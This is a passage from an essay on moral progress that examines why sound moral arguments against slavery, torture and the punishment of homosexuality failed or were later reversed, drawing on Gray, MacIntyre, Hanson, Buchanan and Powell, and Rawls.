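| The Germantown petition, 1688 | Nobody would want to be a slave, so nobody should enslave others | A Quaker meeting willing to decide the question | Quakers banned slaveholding in the 1770s, and the petition resurfaced in 1844 |
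| Jeremy Bentham's essay against punishing homosexuality, around 1785 | Sex between consenting men gives them pleasure and harms nobody else | Readers, because Bentham never published it | England and Wales partly decriminalised it in 1967, and the essay appeared in print in 1978 |

Mozi's followers, the Mohists, had an ingenious reply to people who thought impartial concern was unrealistic. Suppose a man leaving for a war from which he may not return can entrust his family either to a friend who cares for other people's families as he does for his own, or to one who cares only for his own. Mozi said that even someone who mocks impartial concern would choose the first friend. But this shows only that people want others to be impartial. A man could sensibly choose an impartial guardian for his children and go on favouring them himself. The Confucian thinker Mencius made the most damaging objection,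 that a person who cares equally for everyone denies his own father.

Gregory, a bishop in what is now Turkey, was commenting on a verse in which the speaker boasts of having bought slaves. He asked how many coins could buy the likeness of God, and whether a written contract could make one human being the master of another. He is a serious exception to Bradley's claim that no one in antiquity, not even Christians, seriously questioned slavery. Garnsey's *Ideas of Slavery from Aristotle to Augustine* disputes the common assumption that ancient people accepted slavery without question, though it agrees that there was no movement against it. No other leading churchman of the time is known to have taken up Gregory's argument, and a few decades later Augustine taught that slavery was a punishment for sin.

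Four men from Germantown, near Philadelphia, signed the 1688 petition against slavery. They compared Quaker slaveholders with the Turks who captured Christians at sea, and asked whether enslaved people did not have as much right to fight for their freedom as their owners had to keep them enslaved. The local meeting and the one above it each found the matter too weighty to decide and passed it up, and the yearly meeting declined to give a judgement. By the time the petition turned up in 1844, Philadelphia Quakers had long since reached the same conclusion without it, because people such as John Woolman had made the case again.

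Bentham's essay on sex between men failed for a different reason, which is that he never published it. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Peter Singer's explanation that Bentham held back his essays on the subject because he feared ridicule. For the same reason, he left women out of his case for extending the vote. The forum essay concludes that progress in moral philosophy and actual moral progress are "totally decoupled". A commenter replies that they may be only partly decoupled, which is more reasonable. Bentham's silence is evidence of how hostile people were, but not of whether his argument could have changed their minds, because they never saw it. France decriminalized sex between men in 1791 without any help from Bentham's essay, while England went on hanging men for it until 1835.

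### Comparing the explanations

A common explanation for ancient slavery is that there was no workable alternative. Garnsey gives this explanation along with a second, that wealthy households depended on slaves for the kind of life their owners thought worth living. Nigel Pleasants gives a similar account of why abolition came so late, and Bradley adds that Roman writers could imagine a society without slaves only in a mythical past. But slaves were perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the empire's population in the first century, so free people must have done most of the work. Chrysippus defined a slave as a hired hand for life, so he had clearly compared slavery with paid work. Romans could see free labour around them, but they did not see it as a replacement for slavery. The explanation doesn't help with Bentham's case, because a government can stop hanging men for consensual sex without putting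 anything in its place.

Ideas may also fail because nobody organises to spread them. Gregory and Bentham had no organised supporters, and the Quakers changed their rules only after a number of members had pressed the case for years. But the Mohists were among the best-organised thinkers of the ancient world. They obeyed a single leader and were expert at defending besieged towns, help that rulers no longer needed against their neighbours once one emperor ruled all of China. The Stoics had teachers, students and patrons for centuries, but they mainly passed on advice about how to live, which a slave owner could follow without freeing anyone.

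Material interest fits the slavery cases best. Seneca was one of the richest men in Rome, and the Philadelphia meetings included prosperous slaveholders. It doesn't fit Bentham's case, since hardly anybody profited from the executions. Disgust and religious tradition were enough to keep that law in place.

Flaws in their arguments help explain why the Stoics and Mohists failed to persuade more people. The Stoics' view of freedom weakened the case against slavery, and the Mohists never fully answered Mencius. Such flaws don't explain why the Germantown petition against slavery failed, because its argument that nobody would want to be enslaved was essentially the one that persuaded many Quakers seventy years later.

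The loss of texts also explains little. It did keep people from using the petition for 156 years and Bentham's essay for nearly two hundred. But educated Europeans always had access to Seneca's letters and the *Digest* after the Middle Ages, and many who read them defended slavery. A surviving text lets later people retrieve an idea, as Hargrave did, but gives them no particular reason to act on it.

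An idea can also have a ruler's backing and still spread only in part. In the third century BC the Indian emperor Ashoka forbade the slaughter of animals for sacrifice, at least in some places. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum treats the later growth of factory farming as evidence that such ideas failed. They did fail in most of the world, but many people in India still refuse meat for moral reasons. Religious communities taught their children not to eat it long after Ashoka's empire collapsed.

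### Ideas that left no text

We know about these cases because people wrote them down and others preserved the texts, so we don't know about moral ideas that failed without leaving a text. Diogenes Laertius credits Chrysippus with more than 700 books, but none survives complete. Aristotle mentioned people who thought slavery unjust but did not name them. Bradley notes that no extended account by a Roman slave survives, so the views of the people with the best reason to object to slavery are mostly missing.

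An early argument against slavery may have been lost. Philo wrote in the first century AD that the Essenes, a Jewish sect, owned no slaves and condemned slaveholders for violating human equality. If he was right, a community was living without slavery on principle more than 1,600 years before the Germantown petition. Historians are unsure whether to believe him, because a text that many of them attribute to the Essenes includes rules for members who owned slaves. No surviving Essene text explains why they might have rejected slavery.

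A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that thirty out of a hundred sound moral ideas took hold, and that only twenty of the seventy failures left any trace. A historian who knew only of those fifty ideas would think that three in five had succeeded, when the true figure was three in ten.

The table of four ideas is also biased, because people collect the arguments of Gregory, the Germantown petitioners and Bentham for a reason: most people today would think they were right. An equally good argument for something people still reject would probably not appear in the table, because readers would see it as a mistake rather than an idea ahead of its time. So these cases can't show that good arguments are eventually accepted.

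These failures show that good arguments are often not enough. The Germantown petition and Woolman's essay of 1754 both asked Quakers in the same region to imagine themselves as slaves. The yearly meeting declined to act on the petition, but it acted within four years of the essay. Woolman's argument was not much better than the petitioners', but far more Quakers were ready to accept it. By then, other Quakers had been raising the subject for decades, and war on the Pennsylvania frontier had led many of them to ask whether their wealth and political power had corrupted them.

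## Can moral gains be lost, and how are inherited errors found?

People can abandon a moral conclusion even after nearly everyone has accepted it. The political philosopher John Gray thinks every moral gain can be lost this way, and concludes that moral progress is an illusion.

### Gray's argument

In his essay *An illusion with a future*, Gray accepts that scientific knowledge accumulates, and cites humanity's growing power over nature as proof. But he thinks people use this power to serve conflicting needs that stay much the same. Their values conflict too, as justice does with mercy, or freedom from arbitrary power with the avoidance of anarchy. He sees ethics and politics as practical skills for coping with these permanent conflicts. He argues that these skills, unlike scientific knowledge, are easily lost and have to be learned "afresh with each new generation".

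Gray thinks some ways of life are bad for everyone, and he counts the abolition of torture as a real advance, but he denies that such advances accumulate. In an interview with VICE, he defined progress as an advance that serves as the basis for later ones and becomes "more and more irreversible". He said people imagine that a society that abolishes slavery can then achieve democracy, with each gain securing the next.

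Gray also explains why people believe in moral progress. In his account, Christianity taught Europeans that history leads to salvation, and science later gave them an example of steady advance, so secular thinkers came to expect the same of morality. This may be right, but a belief can have a dubious origin and still be true, so his case depends on the historical record.

Gray's argument also depends on his definition of progress. Examples of loss are enough to refute progress as he defines it, but gains can be cumulative without being irreversible, as long as later generations keep enough of them to build on. To refute this more modest kind of progress, he would have to show that the losses leave later generations with little or nothing to use.

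### Torture after 2001

The ban on torture is Gray's favourite example. The United States ratified the United Nations convention against torture in 1994. In August 2002, less than a year after the attacks of 11 September, Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. According to a 2014 Senate committee report, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 of them. In March 2003, CIA interrogators waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed 183 times.

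Gray had published a satirical essay that February proposing a universal right to torture. Fourteen months later, photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq became public.

American officials abandoned the ban on torture before the public did. Paul Gronke and colleagues collected opinion polls from 2001 to 2009 and found that most people opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency. Support later grew, and 53 per cent told the Pew Research Center in 2011 that torturing suspected terrorists was often or sometimes justified. After some politicians defended torture, many of their supporters seem to have adopted their view.

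President Obama ended the programme in January 2009, and in 2015 Congress limited all government interrogators to the methods in the army's manual. Neither had to work out again why torture was wrong, because the treaty and the older military rules were still in place. But prosecutors charged nobody for using the approved techniques, and in 2016 Donald Trump won the presidency after promising to bring back waterboarding and worse.

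Malik (2009), in *Dissecting John Gray's Anatomy*, replies that the widespread condemnation of American torture was itself a sign of moral progress, and that even Donald Rumsfeld, Bush's defence secretary, never considered breaking people on a rack. Malik is right, and officials who denied that waterboarding was torture were at least admitting that torture was wrong. But this is limited comfort, because renaming an old practice is one of the easiest ways to bring it back.

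### From Reconstruction to Jim Crow

During Reconstruction, after the American Civil War, Congress tried to make freed people equal citizens. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race, and about 2,000 Black men held public office. In 1877 federal troops stopped protecting the last Southern governments that depended on Black voters. White Southerners then took the vote away from Black citizens through violence, poll taxes and literacy tests, and imposed the segregation known as Jim Crow. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904.

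This fits Gray's argument closely, because democracy was the gain that abolition was supposed to support. Most Black Southerners could not vote freely again until the Voting Rights Act of 1965, so three generations grew up without a right their great-grandparents had used.

But chattel slavery did not return, and the Fifteenth Amendment stayed in the Constitution. Black churches, newspapers and campaigners kept citing it, and Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965 under the power the amendment had given it 95 years earlier. While white officials ignored the right to vote, it survived in the amendment's text and in the convictions of the people who had lost it.

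### Forced labour in Germany and the Soviet Union

About thirteen million foreigners worked in Germany during the Second World War, most of them under compulsion, and by the summer of 1944 foreigners made up about a quarter of the workforce. The SS hired out concentration camp prisoners to companies by the day. In the Soviet Union, about eighteen million people passed through the labour camps and colonies of the Gulag between 1930 and 1953. Russia had abolished serfdom only in 1861, so some of the first prisoners could have had parents who were born serfs.

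These cases are harder for believers in moral progress to explain than the American ones. Germany had excellent schools and universities, and its people had inherited the same conclusions about slavery as other Europeans. Germans still enslaved people, and foreign armies had to end the practice. The judges at Nuremberg then applied the inherited conclusion by treating enslavement as a crime against humanity. The Allies hanged Fritz Sauckel, who ran the German labour programme, in 1946.

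### Islamic State and the Taliban's code

Unlike those two governments, Islamic State, the armed group that seized much of Iraq and Syria, called what it did slavery. In August 2014 its fighters attacked the Yazidis, a religious minority in northern Iraq. Valeria Cetorelli and colleagues estimated from a survey that the fighters killed about 3,100 people and kidnapped about 6,800. The group sold women and girls as slaves, and that October it published an article in its magazine defending the revival of slavery as a matter of religious law.

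When Islamic State's writers defended slavery, more than 120 Muslim scholars had already written to the group's leader that Muslims had abolished it by universal consensus. The writers did not need to invent a justification, because medieval law books contain detailed rules about slaves, and a tradition that preserves its texts also preserves the parts its followers have stopped using. Islamic State lost the last of its territory in Iraq and Syria in 2019.

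The same explanation may apply to a more recent case. In January 2026 the Afghan human rights group Rawadari made public a code of punishments that the Taliban had sent to Afghanistan's courts. The Georgetown Institute for Women, Peace and Security responded with an article called *The Taliban's New Criminal Regulation Legalizes Slavery, Violence, and Repression of Women* (2026).

The text is less clear than that title. The Afghanistan Analysts Network's English translation is *Penal Code for Courts* (2026). Article 4 allows a husband or "the master of a slave" to administer discretionary punishments, meaning those not fixed by religious law. Article 15 makes offenders liable to such punishments whether they are free or slaves, male or female, Muslims or unbelievers. *COI Query*, a briefing on the United Nations site ReliefWeb, describes Article 15 as making the type of punishment depend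 on whether the offender is free or a slave, but the wording in the translation is that "it makes no difference". Article 9 does vary punishment by social rank, but its four classes, from religious scholars to the "lower classes", do not include slaves.

In *Inside the Islamic Emirate's Penal Code*, Clark presumes that the clerics took the references to slavery from centuries-old books of law, written when slavery was part of life. Afghanistan abolished slavery in its 1923 constitution. Clark reports no case of a court treating anyone as a slave, and the two articles don't set up a market or define who could be a slave. It is therefore too strong to say that the code legalises slavery.

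Dismissing the Code's references to slavery as a clerical slip would be just as wrong. A law that lets masters punish slaves recognises that there can be masters, and Clark points out that the Code sets no limit on how hard they may beat a slave. Many Hazaras, an Afghan minority, have family memories of enslavement in the late nineteenth century. Old wording can also be put to use later, as the Thirteenth Amendment's exception for convicts was.

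### Fifty million people

*Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, the latest worldwide estimate from the International Labour Organization, the International Organization for Migration and the campaign group Walk Free, puts the number of people in modern slavery on any day in 2021 at 49.6 million. Of these, 27.6 million were in forced labour, including 3.9 million whose own governments imposed it, and 22 million were in forced marriages. The estimated total had risen by about 10 million in five years, mostly in forced marriage.

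Gray told VICE that Western countries had "changed the name" of slavery and outsourced it. The figures give him some support, but they measure something broader than chattel slavery. They come from surveys that asked people about their own and their relatives' experiences. Almost nobody they count is another person's legal property, as about one in eight US residents was in 1860. The 2021 estimate is about one person in 160 worldwide. The comparison is rough, because the United States in 1860 was one of the largest slave societies in history, and the 2021 estimate includes forced marriages, which nobody counted in 1860.

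### How much of Gray's claim survives

Gray is right that any moral gain can be lost, sometimes within a few years, and that education and democracy do not prevent this. Recovery is not guaranteed either, since a German victory could have entrenched forced labour and a Confederate victory could have entrenched slavery.

Each generation can inherit some of its ethics. It may have to learn skills such as judging when mercy should outweigh justice afresh, because people acquire them only by practice. But a conclusion such as "no one may own another person" fits in a sentence and can pass to people who have never thought about it. The Americans who ended segregation and the torture programme recovered lost moral gains with the help of conclusions and laws they had inherited.

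Gray also overstates the contrast with science, since scientific knowledge can be lost too, as Britain's cure for scurvy was. But sick sailors forced doctors to look again, whereas a government that takes away its citizens' votes may suffer no harm and even prosper. Moral gains are therefore probably harder to keep than scientific ones, but the difference is one of degree.

A list of disasters also exaggerates how often moral gains are lost, because gains that last attract less attention. France restored slavery in its colonies in 1802, and Texas legalised it in 1836 after breaking away from Mexico, which had abolished it. Since Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, no recognised state seems to have legalised the buying and selling of people again. That record is good, but short compared with the thousands of years in which slavery was legal.

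### Why people take gains back

In most of these cases people still knew the moral conclusion but had decided that it did not protect certain people. To explain this, Buchanan and Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that humans evolved to be capable of both narrow and inclusive moralities, and that their surroundings affect which one they develop. Where strangers bring disease or violence and food is scarce, distrusting outsiders is an advantage. Where life is safe and institutions let strangers cooperate, people can extend concern to them with less risk. Some water fleas develop in a similar way, growing a protective helmet only when the water contains chemical traces of a predator.

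On this account, inclusive morality is fragile because a perceived threat is enough to undermine it, and propagandists can create fear where there is no danger. German posters in occupied Poland identified Jews with lice and typhus. Politicians and newspapers in the American South justified lynching as a defence against rape, but the journalist Ida B. Wells reported in 1892 that mobs had accused only a third of their victims of rape.

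The theory fits Nazi Germany and the Jim Crow South well. It fits torture after 2001 less well, because most Americans opposed torture when they were most afraid, and support rose as the fear receded. If clerics simply copied the Taliban's references to slaves from old books, the theory does not explain them. Some of the supporting evidence compares regions with more and less infectious disease, and these comparisons face the same difficulty as the persistence studies.

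If Buchanan and Powell are right, teaching children the history of slavery only partly protects the moral gain. A society also needs courts, public health and honest reporting, so that people rarely fear one another without cause.

### MacIntyre's fragments

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described a loss that would be much harder to notice. His book *After Virtue* (1981) opens with an imaginary catastrophe. Rioters blame scientists for environmental disasters and burn down laboratories, and a new government abolishes science teaching. Generations later, people try to revive science from torn pages and instruments that nobody knows how to use. They argue about relativity and learn parts of the periodic table by heart, but they lack the theories and methods that gave these things their meaning. MacIntyre thinks modern moral language is in the same state.

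MacIntyre thinks moral rules once belonged to a larger scheme, which Europeans took from Aristotle and combined with Christianity. The scheme described human beings as they are and as they could become if they fulfilled their purpose, and the rules guided them from one to the other. Enlightenment philosophers rejected the idea of a human purpose but kept the rules, and tried to justify them from human nature as it is. MacIntyre argues that this was bound to fail, because the rules were meant to correct that nature. He thinks this is why modern disputes over abortion and war never end.

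MacIntyre's historical parallel is taboo. When Captain Cook's sailors visited Polynesia, the islanders could not explain why men and women must not eat together. In 1819 the Hawaiian king Kamehameha II ate with the women of his court, and the system of taboos soon collapsed. One chief went to war to defend it and lost. He infers that the rules fell so easily because people no longer understood their point.

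An inherited moral conclusion can seem fully preserved when only its wording remains. The ban on torture may have given way quickly in 2002 because few of the officials who had inherited it could explain why it should hold in an emergency.

Slavery fits MacIntyre's account badly, however. Aristotle's scheme had a place for natural slaves, which MacIntyre himself rejects, and the conclusion that slavery is wrong spread during the centuries he treats as a decline. People also came to agree on it instead of disputing it endlessly. MacIntyre thinks human rights do not exist and compared believing in them to believing in witches and unicorns, but governments agreed to forbid slavery in 1948 without agreeing on where rights come from.

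### Presuming in favour of custom

If people inherit rules whose reasons they can't state, they need some way to decide which ones to keep. Conservatives propose a presumption in favour of custom. In 1929 the writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton thought the reformer should not remove it until he had found out why somebody put it there.

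The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend several days preparing bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids to stand for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste, so a sensible person might skip the other steps and slowly poison her family over the years. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about rules of conduct. He thought groups with useful rules grew and attracted imitators, so people might benefit from rules that nobody could justify.

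Buchanan and Powell reply that many inherited prohibitions are invalid, such as those on masturbation, interracial marriage and lending money at interest. They count it as moral progress when people stop condemning such things. A rule can spread because it helps one group dominate another, because it suits the powerful, or because people punish anyone who breaks it. In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed with a mathematical model that punishment can stabilise almost any rule, including one that harms everybody. None of these processes selects for morally sound rules.

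Buchanan and Powell concede in a footnote that dropping a rule can turn out to be a mistake. Their example is the old norm of condemning unmarried women who have children. They say it might be better to keep that norm in an unjust society that gives poor mothers little support. They therefore treat every judgement about progress as provisional.

Whether a custom's age is good evidence that it is sound depends largely on who is harmed if it is bad. If a cassava recipe stops working, the families who follow it fall ill, so a recipe that has lasted for centuries is probably sound. Laws against sex between men did not harm the men who upheld them, and the men they did harm could not safely complain. The age of such a law shows only that its supporters were strong enough to keep it. The presumption in favour of custom is therefore reasonable where the people who follow a custom suffer if it is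 bad and are free to give it up, and weak elsewhere.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus recommends small reforms because people can judge a society like their own more reliably than one very unlike it. Buchanan and Powell largely agree, but warn that small steps may leave the worst injustices untouched. They think this risk is acceptable only if disadvantaged people can make themselves heard and others are free to try very different ways of living.

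### Statistics and kitchen drawers

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that moral knowledge improves much. In *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares morality with statistics and with arranging a home. In statistics, anyone can identify the test a researcher used and trace it back through the teachers who passed it on to the statistician who invented it. When arranging a home, people copy their parents and friends, try things out, and have reasons for what they put in which drawer. They prefer their homes to those of earlier centuries, but mainly because the houses are bigger and the contents better, not because anyone has discovered new principles for organizing drawers.

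Hanson doubts that moral progress is cumulative. The world may seem more moral because people are richer and safer, which makes it easier to behave well. Or standards may drift at random, and each generation sees progress because it judges the past by its own standards. He points out that the moral arguments people cite today closely resemble very old ones.

The history of antislavery arguments partly supports Hanson's view. An abolitionist in 1790 could have used Dio Chrysostom's argument that nobody can justly buy a captive. But the idea of sexual harassment passes the test Hanson applies to statistics, because anyone can trace how it spread from the campaigners who named it to the courts and then to workplace training. Hanson could plausibly reply that harassment became an issue because more women had jobs, but new problems in farming and medicine also prompted much of statistics.

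Since about 2024, Hanson has developed the idea of drift into a broader worry. He argues that cultures stay healthy if there are many of them, they change slowly, and the ones with harmful habits die out. But peace and wealth now protect almost every society from failure, trade and media have merged many cultures into a few, and activists change norms faster than before. He concludes that values can drift in harmful directions with little to correct them. His main evidence is falling birth rates, which are now below replacement in more than half of countries.

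Hanson's worry about drift is a reason for caution about recent moral changes, and it gives conservatives an argument that does not rely on tradition being wise. But the selection pressure whose loss he regrets favored cultures that could survive, and slaveholding societies survived it for thousands of years. If drift explained abolition, one might also expect countries to have drifted in different directions. They all moved toward abolition, though British pressure and imitation account for some of that.

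### Testing one inherited norm

John Rawls described a method for checking inherited moral beliefs, which he called reflective equilibrium. People begin with the judgements they make calmly and without a personal stake. They look for principles that would explain those judgements, and where the two conflict, they revise whichever they have less reason to keep, until the two fit together. Rawls thought a few judgements, such as the rejection of slavery, were firm enough to serve as provisional fixed points that any acceptable principle must respect. They are provisional because someone could in theory find a reason to give them up.

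The method can be tried on the inherited belief that parents may hit their children to discipline them. In 1860, an English judge stated the traditional rule at the trial of a schoolmaster who had beaten a boy to death. He said a parent or teacher could inflict "moderate and reasonable" punishment to correct what was evil in a child.

1. Start from the fixed point. If slavery is wrong, a master's power to beat his slaves is wrong, even when he says that he does it for their own good. Anyone with power over another person can say that, so it cannot be a sufficient reason for hitting a child either.
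2. Propose a principle that explains this judgement, such as that nobody may do to a dependant what would be wrong to do to an independent adult.
3. Check the principle against other judgements. Parents send children to bed and make them take medicine, and it would be a crime to treat a neighbour like that. Most people are far surer that bedtimes are permissible than they are of the principle.
4. So revise the principle. Perhaps people may use force on a dependant only if it serves the dependant's interests and no gentler method would work as well.
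5. Apply the new version, which makes the question partly factual. In 2016 Elizabeth Gershoff and Andrew Grogan-Kaylor combined studies of about 160,000 children and found that those whose parents smacked them tended to be more aggressive and to have more mental health problems.

These studies do not prove that smacking caused the harm, since difficult children may get smacked more. But the revised principle requires evidence that gentler methods would fail, and the studies provide none. The inherited belief in smacking therefore loses its support, while the belief in bedtimes keeps it. Sweden banned smacking in 1979, and dozens of countries have followed.

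### Is this circular?

Reflection faces the same parity problem as trust, because its result depends on which judgements a person starts with. A planter who treated the rightness of slavery as settled could use reflection to reach a consistent defence of it. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) press this objection with an imaginary person who begins by firmly believing that people ought occasionally to kill someone at random. Bringing all his principles into line with that belief would not make it more reasonable.

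Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, find a similar difficulty in more sophisticated theories. They point out that doctors can judge whether a drug works by relying on the method used to test it, such as a double-blind trial. Anderson and Kitcher likewise judge a moral change by the method that produced it, and favour one that gives everyone affected an equal hearing. But Blunden and Lane argue that nobody would choose this method without already accepting moral universalism, the view that all human beings have equal moral standing because they are human. That view has become widespread only recently, so its spread is one of the changes the method was supposed to assess.

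Their solution is to ask what universalism does for the people who hold it. Large modern societies depend on cooperation between strangers, and people cooperate more readily with those who treat everyone as an equal. Following Henrich, they trace part of the change to the medieval Church, whose bans on marrying relatives weakened Europe's great kinship groups and made people deal more with outsiders. The benefit depends on sincerity, because someone who respects strangers only when it is useful can't be trusted. They treat universalism as one of Wittgenstein's hinges and argue that people in such societies have good reason to be confident in it, though they do not claim that this proves it true.

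This gives citizens of modern states a reason to keep universalism, but it does less to explain what was wrong with slavery. Merchants in eighteenth-century Liverpool and Amsterdam trusted strangers across oceans while trading in human beings. They needed the confidence of bankers and sea captains but not the goodwill of their captives, so universalism with an exception for Africans could have served them just as well. Blunden and Lane point out that theories of racial difference arose partly to justify such exceptions. They think that once people accept universalism, every exception needs a reason, and anyone can examine whether it is good.

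Some inherited moral errors can be found without relying on a moral premise. Buchanan and Powell describe how societies that keep women or people of colour out of education produce the apparent evidence of inferiority that they use to justify keeping them out. Once enough of them go to school, observers can see that the belief is false, whatever they think about equality. Inequality also hides suffering from people who are otherwise kind. Buchanan and Powell repeat Tocqueville's story of a French noblewoman who wrote an affectionate letter to her daughter and mentioned in passing that the authorities had broken the leader of a tax protest on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She thought it a fine example, though these people were her neighbours, because she had never had to deal with them as equals.

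The method remains partly circular, because no school or experiment can establish that another person's suffering matters. It could not have identified any mistake by a planter who knew every fact about the people he owned and did not care. But few defenders of slavery took that position in public. They relied on factual claims about the people they enslaved, which their opponents could check.
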